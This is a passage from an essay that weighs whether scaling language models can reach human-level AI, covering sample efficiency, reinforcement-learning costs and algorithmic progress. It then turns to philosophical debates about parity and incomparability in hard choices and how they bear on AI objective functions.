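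Patel objected that reinforcement learning does give models goals, such as solving olympiad problems. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where a system only has to work out the consequences of its assumptions, but said that an agent in the physical world has to learn what the consequences are. Patel then asked why developers could not start with a language model and add learning from experience. Sutton replied that nothing in principle prevents it, but that researchers who start from human knowledge have always become locked into that approach. This is a weak reason to reject the plan, because AlphaGo began by imitating human Go games and still went on to beat the best human players after improving through self-play. Its successor AlphaZero did better without the human games.

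Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, he calls language models an amazing scientific breakthrough but estimates that fluent language is "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", without saying how that would be measured. Javed adds that they object only to systems that stop learning after pre-training, not to pre-training itself, which is a milder position than the "dead end" reported in headlines. Sutton's basic view has not changed, though. 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, quotes him in July as disappointed by eight years of reliance on human data but glad that AI agents are bringing the field back to learning from experience.

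Javed and Sutton base their argument for continual learning on what they call the *big world hypothesis*. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents, so every agent has to work with rough approximations and revise them as it goes. Sutton thinks relying on synthetic data is a mistake for the same reason, because the programs that generate it are far simpler than the world. When an interviewer pointed out that some companies train self-driving cars mostly in simulation, Javed answered that engineers had to keep correcting the simulators by hand.

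The technical obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network that adjusts all its parameters to fit one new example can lose much of what it had learned. Sutton proposes giving each parameter its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that most parameters hardly move. The system would also keep adding a few new units with random connections, to give it fresh material to learn with. Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch this way. Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts, which Javed concedes is impossible with today's technology.

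LeCun wants different data as well as a different learner. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and left Meta to build *world models*, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and predict the results of actions. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, reports that LeCun's company, AMI Labs, uses a design he calls a Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture. This type of network predicts a compressed description of what comes next. It might predict that a falling cup will break on the floor without predicting where each splinter will land.

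In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun pointed out that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, but nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (凤凰网, *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). The same day, he said that AI merely replays knowledge people already have, except in mathematics and software development (박, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 2026). He still holds his main view, but the exception is significant because developers can most easily reward a model for correct results in mathematics and programming. A defender of scaling can therefore say that models get beyond imitation wherever training rewards them for it.

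Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, describes a study by LeCun and Randall Balestriero. They claim that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. The result counts against the view that size makes up for poor data. Amodei doesn't hold that view, since he includes the quality and breadth of data in his list of what matters.

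Sutskever has changed his mind the most. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built the GPT models. In November 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said another age of research was beginning. He thought scaling up another hundredfold would make a difference but would not transform what models can do, because they generalise much worse than people. Outsiders cannot yet judge the alternative from his company, Safe Superintelligence. 钛媒体's *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来*, published in July 2026, put the company's value at $32 billion and noted that it had no public product.

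Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzle tests around a definition of intelligence that he published in 2019. He defines it as efficiency in acquiring new skills. In a much simplified form, for learners that reach the same level of skill:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

The difficulty of a task depends on how far it differs from anything the learner has practised. Two systems with equal scores can differ greatly in intelligence if one needed a thousand times as much practice. Chollet long maintained that language models could not adapt to anything really new. When OpenAI's o3 did well on his first test in December 2024, he accepted that o3 could, and in 2025 he cut his forecast for human-level AI from about ten years to about five. He still thinks that developers need to combine neural networks with a search for short programs.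 His newest test, ARC-AGI-3, measures how many actions people and machines need to master an unfamiliar game.

### Trillions of words

All four complain in some form of low sample efficiency, and the table gives rough figures for it. The organisers of the BabyLM competition, which challenges researchers to train models on child-sized amounts of text, use the figure for a 13-year-old as a guide. The figures for the model and the four-year-old come from LeCun, in 新浪网's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026).

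| Learner | Input | Rough amount |
|---|---|---|
| 13-year-old | Words heard and read | Up to 100 million |
| Someone who hears talk 16 hours a day for 80 years | Words heard | 4 billion |
| Large language model | Tokens of text | 20–30 trillion |
| The same model | Bytes, at 3 per token | 60–90 trillion |
| Four-year-old | Bytes through the optic nerve, at 2 million a second for 16,000 waking hours | 115 trillion |

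If a token counts as a word, the model is trained on at least 200,000 times as many words as the 13-year-old has encountered. By LeCun's measure, though, the four-year-old has taken in more data than the model. LeCun concludes that developers will never reach human-level AI by training on text alone.

These two comparisons support different complaints. The word count suggests that language models need too much data, while the byte count suggests that they get too little, or the wrong kind. Anyone who uses both has to explain how a child can learn from both far less data than a model and far more. One answer is that most of the bytes are repetition, since a nursery wall looks much the same from one second to the next, but then the raw count is a poor measure of how much a child learns from seeing. People blind from birth are another reason to doubt that measure, because they grow up to be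 as intelligent as anyone else without any of this visual data. They can still touch, hear and move about, however, so their case leaves open whether a system could manage with text alone. Many leading models also learn from images and sound.

Amodei argues that the count of words compares the wrong things, because evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain, while a language model starts without that shaping. He told Patel that pre-training should therefore be placed somewhere between human evolution and a human lifetime of learning. He placed a model's use of its *context*, the text in front of it, between long-term and short-term human learning. He said that a trained model with a context of a million tokens adapts very well to what that context contains.

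This reply explains part of the gap. Evolution tried out an enormous number of nervous systems, and people who praise a child's efficiency don't count those trials. But evolution could pass on only a small amount of information. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds about 750 megabytes, or about 1/80,000 of 60 terabytes of text. Children must therefore inherit mostly a good way of learning, along with some rough wiring and a few instincts. Sutton and Sutskever think language models lack such a way of learning. Amodei can answer that pre-training produces one too, and that it shows up when the model works within a context.

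If models can already learn on the fly, Patel asked, why do companies build so many reinforcement learning environments to teach them particular skills, such as using Slack or another piece of software? He pointed out that new employees don't have to train in thousands of simulated offices first. Amodei answered that Anthropic is trying to give the model enough variety to generalise, as GPT-2 did, rather than teach it every skill.

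His answer explains why developers use training environments, but not why they need so many. If broad training teaches a model how to learn, it should need less special training for each new piece of software, and eventually none. A developer could check this by measuring how many practice tasks a model needs to learn its first, tenth and hundredth application. A falling number would support Amodei, while a steady one would support Sutton. Public experiments on transfer, such as those by Cheng and colleagues, have been too narrow to show who is right.

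A model's context is also limited. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or some 83 hours of continuous talk, perhaps two working weeks. Someone who has been in a job for a year remembers far more than that, and has also changed with practice. Developers can have a model write notes to itself, or retrain it on records of its work. Javed says that Cursor, which makes programming software, already updates its models from its users' behaviour. But it pools data from thousands of people, which does little for one person who wants to teach a model something specific.

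### What a tenfold increase buys

Even if sample efficiency doesn't matter to customers, scaling could fail by becoming too expensive. When performance rises with the logarithm of the inputs, steady gains require exponentially growing inputs. In October 2025, Toby Ord estimated how fast costs would rise for reinforcement learning. He began with OpenAI's charts of o1's scores against training compute and reasoning compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each chart covers roughly a hundredfold range.

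1. A hundredfold increase in reasoning compute raised o1's score on AIME, the mathematics exam, from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in training compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so the second line is about half as steep.
2. At half the slope, going from 20% to 80% takes twice as many tenfold steps, or 10,000 times the training compute. Results for o1 and o3 together fit this, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.
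3. Ten times the training compute therefore buys about as much as letting the model reason for three times as long.
4. Earlier estimates suggest that 1,000 times the reasoning compute is worth about 100 times the pre-training compute, which is roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Doubling the number of tenfold steps again, such a step would take a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

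On these figures, each tenfold increase adds about 15 percentage points on AIME. The early increases still took little compute, because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. The table shows the compute required, with pre-training set to 1.

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
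| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row brings the same gain, but the first step takes 9% more compute and the last takes more than nine times as much. Ord thought that xAI had already matched its pre-training compute with Grok 4 in July 2025, and that the other leading companies were not far behind.

Ord attributes the poor returns to how little a model learns from each attempt. In pre-training, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In reinforcement learning, it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right, which is at most one bit of information. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

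Sutton, who wants machines to learn from reward throughout their lives, faces the same problem. When Patel asked whether reward carries enough information, Sutton said that an agent learns from everything it senses. He said reward is a small but crucial part, and most of the learning goes into a model of what follows from what. So most of his agent's learning would be prediction, as in pre-training, but the agent would predict the results of its own actions.

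The million-fold figure is the least certain part of Ord's estimate because it multiplies several rough conversions. If reinforcement learning needed one and a half times as many tenfold increases as longer reasoning does, instead of twice as many, the figure would fall to about 30,000. AIME scores are also an awkward measure of ability because they cannot go above 100%. The smaller claim, that tenfold more training gives about the same gain as threefold longer reasoning, is better supported, though it still relies on one company's charts.

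Since then, costs and income have both risen. Ord later estimated that most companies could scale up reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pre-training, and could afford another tenfold increase after that. He expected at most a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027, so good results in 2026 don't refute him. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had added another few billion dollars of revenue in January 2026 alone. Developers can bear exponential costs as long as customers pay that much more for each improvement. The fall in running costs that Altman relies on helps users, but it doesn't make the next improvement cheap for the first developer to achieve it.

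Chess shows that a technology can reach human level even when its returns are logarithmic. In a 2025 podcast, Erdil and Barnett, then researchers at the institute Epoch AI, discuss how far programs had to improve to go from the level of a middling club player, rated about 1200, to that of a world champion, rated about 2800. Erdil estimates that it took five tenfold gains from computing power and better software combined, or about 320 rating points per gain. Programmers achieved this 100,000-fold gain partly through better software, and the argument over scaling depends a good deal on how large software's share usually is.

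### Compute or better ideas

Buying more compute is a sensible plan if compute has produced most of the progress so far, but if most of it came from better algorithms and data, critics can say that compute has been credited with progress that was due to ideas.

Researchers at Epoch AI, led by Anson Ho, published the best-known estimate of how quickly language-model methods improve in 2024. They collected more than 200 results from language models predicting standard bodies of text between 2012 and 2023. They then fitted a scaling law in which a given number of parameters and tokens counted for more each year as methods improved. The compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months, although the data were consistent with anything from 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, methods became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Compute grew faster still, and the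 team attributed 60–95% of the improvement in prediction to it.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, examined where the efficiency gains came from. They started from a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, derived from Epoch's work, which means the compute needed for the same performance halved about every nine months. They took small modern models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra compute it took to make up for the loss. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Others described in the literature added less than another tenfold, so the combined gain was less than 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold they set out to explain.

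Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. As compute increased, the transformer's loss fell faster, so its advantage grew. Suppose, as an invented example, that the advantage grows as compute to the power 0.4. With 100 units of compute, the transformer would do as well as an LSTM with about six times as much. With a million units, it would do as well as an LSTM with about 250 times as much. Extrapolating from their experiments, the researchers could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the change to transformers.

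Defenders of scaling can reply that the transformer supports their case, because it would have been only a modest improvement without large training runs. Critics can point out that the most valuable step of the decade was a new design, and that using the same compute to train LSTMs would have achieved far less. Both are right, because the effects of design and compute multiply, which makes it hard to say what share of the progress belongs to each.

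The finding also means that early results from Oak Lab will prove little either way, because a method can look ordinary in a small experiment and still outperform others at scale. Javed expects the lab's methods to do worse than the best language models at first. Finding out whether they catch up will eventually take a lot of compute, and Sutton would agree that a good method has to scale.

Both estimates are seriously limited because they measure how well models predict text and stop in 2023, before reasoning models. We can learn little from them about reinforcement learning, better data for it, or how much of the progress since 2024 came from either.

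More recent evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic gave it access to internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders cannot check this fully, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

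The finding supports the critics on one point. If help with research can double the pace of progress, then progress depends heavily on better methods, and Amodei's remark that clever new techniques matter very little looks too strong. On the larger question, the finding supports Amodei, because language models, the supposed wrong route, are speeding up the search for whatever is missing. Even if Sutskever is right that the next advance has to come from research, scaled-up models may do much of that research. Ord's estimate also assumes that methods stay as they are, which is less likely if research speeds up. Sutton and LeCun can fairly answer that they already expect language models to do well on well-specified tasks. METR's estimate doesn't measure whether a model gets better at a job by doing it for a year.

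## The case that some hard choices have no best answer to compute

The disputes over scaling and impossibility concern whether a machine could find the answers that people find. The optimisation view of choice assumes that every set of options has an answer, either a single best option or several tied for first place. Ruth Chang and other philosophers deny this even for ordinary choices, such as which career to pursue. Their argument is about the structure of value, so it does not depend on what computers can do.

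### The optimisation view at full strength

In a crude version of the view, pleasure, friendship and money all contain different amounts of one valuable substance, and a good chooser gets as much of it as possible. The version that economists and decision theorists use doesn't need any such substance. It starts from comparisons between pairs of options and makes a few assumptions about them, called axioms. The two most basic are:

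- *Completeness*: for any options A and B, A is at least as good as B, or B is at least as good as A. If both are true, they are equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if A is at least as good as B, which is at least as good as C, then A is also at least as good as C.

For a finite list of options, these two axioms guarantee that each option can have a number u such that

u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A is at least as good as B.

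The proof gives each option a score equal to the number of options on the list, including itself, that it is at least as good as. If law is better than teaching and teaching is better than retail, law scores 3, teaching 2 and retail 1. By transitivity, any option that counts toward a worse option's score also counts toward a better one's. The better option also counts toward its own score but not toward the worse one's, so it always scores higher.

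These scores show only the order. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used two further axioms to get more informative numbers from gambles. According to *continuity*, if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. According to *independence*, replacing one prize in a gamble with a better one always improves the gamble. If law has a utility of 1 and retail has a utility of 0, and teaching for certain is exactly as good as a 70% chance of law and a 30% chance of retail, then teaching has a utility of 0.7. Expected utility then ranks every possible gamble.

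Anyone whose preferences meet all four axioms therefore chooses as if they were maximising a single number, however many things they care about. This makes the optimisation view much harder to dismiss than the crude version, because a critic has to reject at least one of the axioms.

The critics discussed here mostly target completeness, which assumes that any two options can be compared and that, if they can, one must be better than, worse than or exactly as good as the other. The second assumption is called *trichotomy*. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz denies the first and Chang denies the second. The fact that people always end up choosing something does not show that completeness holds. Someone who has to accept one of two jobs by Friday will accept one, whether or not they have judged it to be at least as good as the other.

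### A small pay rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Call the legal career L, the musical career M, and the same legal career with an extra $1,000 a year L+. Chang calls the argument that follows the *small-improvement argument*.

1. Neither L nor M is better for this person.
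2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than M, because an extra $1,000 doesn't settle the matter.
4. If L and M were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than M. L+ is better than L but not better than M, so L and M are not equally good.
5. So L is not better than M, worse than M or equally good.

No single scale of numbers can fit all three judgements.

| Judgement | What a single scale requires | Example |
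|---|---|---|
| Neither L nor M is better | u(L) = u(M), because one of two different numbers is always larger | 70 and 70 |
| L+ is better than L | u(L+) > u(L) | 71 and 70 |
| L+ is not better than M | u(L+) ≤ u(M) | 71 would have to be no more than 70 |

Changing the numbers doesn't help, since the same contradiction arises even if the pay rise adds only 0.001. It arises only when someone combines security and artistic satisfaction into one scale. The judgements are consistent if each has its own scale. Suppose L scores 8 for security and 3 for artistic satisfaction, L+ scores 9 and 3, and M scores 4 and 9. Suppose also that one career is better than another if and only if it scores at least as high on both scales and higher on one. Then L+ is better than L, and M is neither better nor worse than either of them.

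Leonard Savage and Duncan Luce discussed similar patterns of preference in the 1950s, and Raz applied the idea to value in 1986. *Hard Choices* (Chang, 2017) cites research suggesting that people do make such judgements. The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is about what the judgements mean and whether they are true.

### Parity

Chang's explanation is that L and M can still be compared and are *on a par*, which makes this what she calls a hard choice.

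On her account, when one option is better than another, the difference between them is greater than zero and favours one option. When they are equally good, the difference is zero. When they are on a par, the difference is greater than zero but favours neither option. This can happen because valuable things differ in kind as well as in amount. For example, two essays might both deserve a B, one because it is original but poorly developed and the other because it is well written but only repeats what the class covered. They are in the same "neighbourhood" of quality without being equally good.

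A sceptic could fairly object that "a difference that favours neither side" describes parity without showing that it exists. Chang, in *3 Dogmas of Normativity*, argues that trichotomy at least needs a defence. She imagines people who recognise only "better" and "worse", and who say that two things cannot be compared if neither holds. One of them is baffled when a visitor tells him, "Your talk was as interesting as mine". We would think he had overlooked a way things can compare, and Chang suggests we may have overlooked one too. The story supports her claim that trichotomy is not true by definition, but it doesn't show that there is a fourth relation.

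Chang suspects that people accept trichotomy because numbers have been so useful for measuring the physical world, and two numbers must be equal unless one is greater.

Parity is easy to confuse with other reasons a choice might seem hard. Chang thinks we should view flipping a coin differently in each case.

| Explanation | What it means for the two careers | Is a coin flip reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
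| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but the chooser can't tell | Possibly, if there is nothing more to find out |
| No common unit | Nobody can say by how much one is better, though one may still be better | Only if neither is better |
| Incomparability | They do not compare at all | No worse than any other method, because reasons give no verdict |
| Vagueness | Nothing settles whether "better" applies | Yes, because any way of settling it will do |
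| Parity | They compare, but neither is better and they are not equal | No |

The lack of a common unit is the easiest explanation to rule out, because a choice can be easy without such a unit. No unit measures how much a slice of apple pie and a lifetime's achievement each contribute to a good life, yet the achievement obviously contributes more.

Chang thinks a coin flip is perfectly rational if two options are exactly equal. When neither option is better, she thinks a flip is out of place only if the two are on a par. This fits how people think about careers, since someone who flipped a coin between law and music would seem to be avoiding the decision. But that may be because careers matter a great deal. Chang holds that desserts and hairstyles can also be on a par, and few people would see anything wrong with flipping a coin between lemon sorbet and apple pie.

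### Commitment and drifting

Chang argues that when the reasons for two careers are on a par, a person can choose between them by creating a new reason. She distinguishes *given reasons*, which come from facts such as a job's salary or what a person happens to want, from *will-based reasons*, which people create by *commitment*.

Suppose someone's given reasons for philosophy and law are on a par. They may put their will behind the intellectual excitement of philosophy, which gives them a further reason to choose it, and they may then have most reason overall to become a philosopher. Someone else with the same given reasons might commit to the financial security of law and have most reason to become a lawyer. Neither has made a mistake. Chang thinks people partly make themselves who they are by choosing in this way.

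Commitment has limits. Nobody can create a sufficient reason for murder by committing to it, because the given reasons for and against murder are not on a par. Unlike a promise, a commitment does not need anyone else's acceptance, and a person can withdraw it a moment later.

People can also *drift* into an option instead of committing to it. They choose it without putting their will behind it, perhaps because it is the easiest path or would please their parents. "Law schools are populated with drifters", Chang remarks in *Hard Choices*. She considers drifting as rational as committing, since a drifter does not act against any given reason. This makes her objection to flipping a coin harder to defend. If someone may become a lawyer because it is the easiest path, it is unclear why they may not let a coin decide.

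Another problem is how a reason can bind someone who can cancel it at will. Chang answers that given reasons can also disappear suddenly. Depression might destroy a person's passion for philosophy overnight, along with the reason it gave them to study the subject. If a pill could do the same instantly, she adds, we would not conclude that the passion had never provided a real reason. So a reason can be real even if it is fragile. But people usually want a commitment to keep them going when they are tempted to give up, and a reason they can cancel at will is not much help then.

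Philip Pettit agrees with Chang that options can be on a par, but rejects this account of commitment. *On Three Dogmas of Normativity* (Pettit 2023) explains values by imagining how creatures like us would have come to have them. People need others to rely on them, so they declare what they want in a way that leaves them no excuse for later acting otherwise. Such a declaration is risky unless they will still want the thing when tempted. Whatever attracts people in this steady way becomes one of their values. But people make these declarations in different roles, as employees, friends, lovers or citizens, and have different values in each. Pettit sees no reason to expect that the values of these roles will always add up to one ranking, which is why he accepts parity.

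He has two objections to will-based reasons. People gradually build a self for others to rely on by making declarations, but he doesn't think that investing in this self gives people reasons in the way a value does. He also denies that they control this investment, because they cannot withdraw it whenever they wish. Chang could reply that committing to a career is more deliberate than building a self over the years. The disagreement matters less for the optimisation view, since parity would refute that view even if nobody could create a reason by an act of will.

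### Ignorance

The least radical alternative to parity is that one career is better and the chooser doesn't know which. Suppose someone can't tell by looking which of two large jars of mixed coins is worth more. Adding one coin to the first jar makes it worth more than before, but they still can't tell whether it is worth more than the second. This is the same pattern as with the careers, even though each jar has an exact value that a bank could work out. The small-improvement argument depends on the claim that L+ is not better than M, which doesn't follow from the chooser being unable to tell that L+ is better.

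Chang answers with cases in which the chooser is the authority. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to them at that moment. A spoonful of whipped cream improves the pie, but the improved pie still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. No expert could tell them they were wrong. Chang makes the same point about a more serious choice, between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

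Chang acknowledges that people's judgements about their own tastes have a margin of error, and suggests adding more cream if the improvement is too small to notice. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because it is easier to notice that a pie has improved than to compare it with a sorbet, so someone could be right about the improvement and still be wrong about the comparison. She also has to extend the point from desserts to careers, and nobody is an authority on how their career will turn out.

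But accepting the ignorance view also means believing in precise facts that perhaps nobody could ever discover. If one career must be better or the two must be equal, then as the legal salary rises there must be an exact point at which law overtakes music, say $143,217 a year. Nothing about the person or the careers seems to fix that figure. Chang similarly finds it implausible that the pleasure of a hot bath could be, in quality, 1.246 times that of bungee jumping.

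### Raz and incomparability

Raz accepts the small-improvement argument but concludes that L and M cannot be compared. He thinks some valuable things depend on people's refusal to compare them. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum of money to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks regarding companionship and money as incomparable is part of what makes a person capable of companionship. In his view, someone who takes the money is incapable of that kind of relationship but isn't acting against reason, because companionship isn't worth more than money. Chang objects that this makes incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

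Chang also argues that Raz cannot explain how people choose rationally between incomparable options. In one of his examples, a person choosing between a pear and a banana takes the pear because they want it. If that want is relevant to the choice, she argues, it should have counted when they compared the fruits, and the pear would have been better. If it is not relevant, counting it afterwards changes what the choice is about.

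This is less damaging than it sounds because, as Chang herself notes, Raz may only be assuming that a choice is rational if there is a reason for it and no overall reason against it. By that standard, someone who takes the pear because they fancy it has chosen rationally.

Chang's main argument that such options can be compared uses the example of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative than the other, and they don't seem equally creative. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart can be compared with the last sculptor. Chang claims that one small difference in creativity cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart can be compared with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

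The argument resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. If "comparable" is vague in the same way, a series of harmless steps could lead from a true claim to a false one.

### Broome and vagueness

John Broome thinks vagueness explains all such hard choices. In his chapter in Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), he compares "better" with "redder". A pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple definitely is not. Some colours in between are borderline, and nothing settles whether they are redder than the orange.

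Broome uses a theory of vagueness in which a vague word has many *sharpenings*, or ways of making it precise. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. L+ is better than M on some sharpenings of "better" but not on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that L+ is better. The small-improvement argument therefore cannot rely on the premise that L+ is not better than M.

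This explanation has an advantage over Raz's and Chang's because everyone already agrees that vagueness exists. It also fits the fact that law becomes progressively more attractive as its pay rises. Within a vague zone, each rise makes law better than music on more of the sharpenings. If law were definitely not better than music, worse than it or equally good, it would be harder to explain how a small rise could bring law closer to being better.

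Broome used to rely on a more ambitious argument, the *collapsing principle*. Under this principle, X is definitely better than Y if Y is definitely not better than X, but it is not definite that X is not better than Y. Luke Elson refuted this as a universal rule with the example of a traveller who prefers large countries but doesn't otherwise care about size. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case of a large country, so Ireland is definitely no better than France. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better. But if France doesn't count as large, the traveller likes the two equally. Broome accepts the counterexample and now relies on other arguments.

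In one of them, a student described by Jean-Paul Sartre has to choose in wartime France between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces. In Broome's version, the student can leave on Monday by a fairly safe route but decides to stay. On Tuesday he leaves by a more dangerous route, the only one still open. Each decision seems permissible by itself, yet he has taken the dangerous route when he could have taken the safe one, which was definitely better.

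Vagueness explains what went wrong. However we make the vague comparison precise, if staying is at least as good as the safe route, it is better than the dangerous one. So either the safe route was better than staying when the student chose on Monday, or staying was better than the dangerous route when he chose on Tuesday. He definitely chose a worse option on one of those days, though there may be no fact about which. Chang can say that committing to his mother on Monday would have given him a new reason to stay on Tuesday. Broome replies that this doesn't help with people who drift, or with those whose options remain incommensurable even after they commit.

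In her chapter in the same book, Chang argues that hard choices differ from cases of vagueness. If it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, people can settle the matter simply by deciding to call him bald. But someone who arbitrarily decides to call the legal career better has not settled whether it is. She thinks the same is true even when little is at stake, as when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings. This seems right about careers, but someone who thinks hard choices are cases of vagueness can explain it without parity. People use "better" to decide what to do, so it makes sense that they can't settle how it applies merely by choosing how to speak.

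### The logic of "better"

In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) argue that completeness is part of the logic of comparative words. In their view, if two things can be assessed for height, either one is taller or they are equally tall, and "better" follows the same rule. They call Chang a proponent of incomparability because they count two items as incomparable whenever neither is at least as good as the other.

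Some of their arguments use Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything not good. Suppose the standard for a "good career" falls between L and L+, so that L+ is good and L is not. If M is good, it is better than L. If M is not good, L+ is better than M. Either way, one of the original judgements in the small-improvement argument is false.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) defends the possibility of incomparability against arguments that start from this principle. Someone who accepts parity has a good reason to doubt the principle. M might be a good career because of its artistic rewards, while L's salary falls just short of the standard for a good career, without M being better overall. The appeal to language is strongest for words such as "tall", which concern a single dimension, and less persuasive for "good", which covers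 many.

Even if completeness is a logical truth, "better" can still be vague. Every way of making it precise could give a complete ranking without any one of those ways being the correct one.

### Money pumps

A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the person making it, that is certain to leave them worse off. Decision theorists first used such examples to argue against circular preferences. Someone who prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will pay a little for each exchange and end up with what they started with, but with less money.

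A similar argument applies to gaps in a ranking. Let L− be the legal career with $1,000 less a year.

1. The person has L and swaps it for M, which is not worse.
2. They swap M for L−, which is not worse than M.
3. They pay $500 to exchange L− for L, which is better.

They now have the career they started with and $500 less, and the same thing could happen again. According to this argument, if a rational person would never allow this, a rational person's ranking cannot have gaps.

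The argument is weaker against gaps than against circular preferences, because a person with circular preferences wants to make every exchange, while a person with a gap is free to make the first two but could refuse either. They could also refuse L− by following a rule never to accept an option worse than one they had already given up. But if Sartre's student sincerely regretted staying, that rule would stop him from taking the only route still open.

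Broome has suggested that a person who ends up worse off in this way isn't irrational if they have disowned the earlier choice. Endorsing both choices at once would be puzzling. Others point out that someone who keeps changing careers has misunderstood what makes a career worthwhile, since most careers reward people who stay in them.

Even if the money-pump argument succeeds, it shows that a person should have complete preferences, not that one set of preferences is correct. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines X as better than Y if people are rationally required to prefer X, and the two as on a par if people may rationally prefer either. Two people could then rank L and M in opposite ways, each with a complete ranking that nobody could exploit, without either being mistaken about value.

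### What each view leaves for a calculation to find

| If this view is right | Is there one complete ranking by value? | What could a calculation find? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Yes | The best option, if it had all the facts |
| Completeness is part of the logic of "better" | Yes, though it may be vague which ranking it is | The best option, unless vagueness gets in the way |
| Vagueness | Each sharpening gives one, but none is uniquely correct | The options that are best on at least one sharpening |
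| Incomparability | No | The options that no other option beats |
| Parity | No | The options that no other option beats, before anyone commits |
| Gaps in a person's preferences are irrational | Not necessarily | The best option by that person's own ranking |

Even if Chang's account of parity is false, the optimisation view doesn't follow. Raz also denies that there is one complete ranking. On Broome's view, it is definitely true that either one career is better or the two are equal, since every sharpening agrees on that, but there may be no definite fact about which of these holds. Only the ignorance view and a version of the logical view without vagueness clearly leave a single correct answer for an optimiser to find.

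The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes an *optimal* option, which is at least as good as every alternative, from a *maximal* one, which is not worse than any alternative. If a person can choose between L, L+ and M, no option is optimal. L+ and M are maximal, but L is not, because L+ is better than L. A calculation is still useful here because it can eliminate L. If a hundred careers were available, it might eliminate ninety-five, but it couldn't rank the remaining five on a single scale of value.

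Risk complicates these choices further. Caspar Hare describes a case that can be applied to the two careers, in which a fair coin decides the outcome of two plans. The first plan gives a person law plus $1,000 if the coin lands heads, and music plus $1,000 if it lands tails. The second gives music for heads and law for tails, with no extra money. The first plan looks better because it offers the same chances of the same careers and adds $1,000 either way. But it would not give a better result on either heads or tails, because law plus $1,000 is not better than music, and music plus $1,000 is not better than law. Hare thinks the person should choose the first plan, but philosophers still disagree about whether there is a reason to choose it.

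Chang thinks decision theory needs new foundations, with models that represent parity and incomparability separately and include commitment alongside preference and indifference. She extends the criticism to cost-benefit analysis and the design of AI. The small-improvement argument alone would not justify so large a change. A decision theorist who accepted it could stop requiring completeness and look for maximal options, and would need to model commitment only if Chang is also right that people can create reasons by an act of will.

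## Whether AI systems must treat every choice as optimisation

Ruth Chang thinks hard choices reveal a flaw in the design of AI that more compute will not remove. Her objection, which the philosopher Bryce Goodman shares, goes roughly like this:

1. Developers train an AI system with an objective function, which gives each result a single number.
2. Of any two numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so the system treats every pair of options as better and worse or as equal.
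3. In a hard choice, neither option is better and they are not equally good.
4. So every objective function misrepresents hard choices, however carefully developers pick it.
5. More compute helps a system find the highest-scoring option, but it doesn't correct the scores.

A weak career-advice program might recommend law to someone on Monday and music to the same person on Tuesday. After more training it might recommend law every time, which would look like progress even though law was never a better choice than music.

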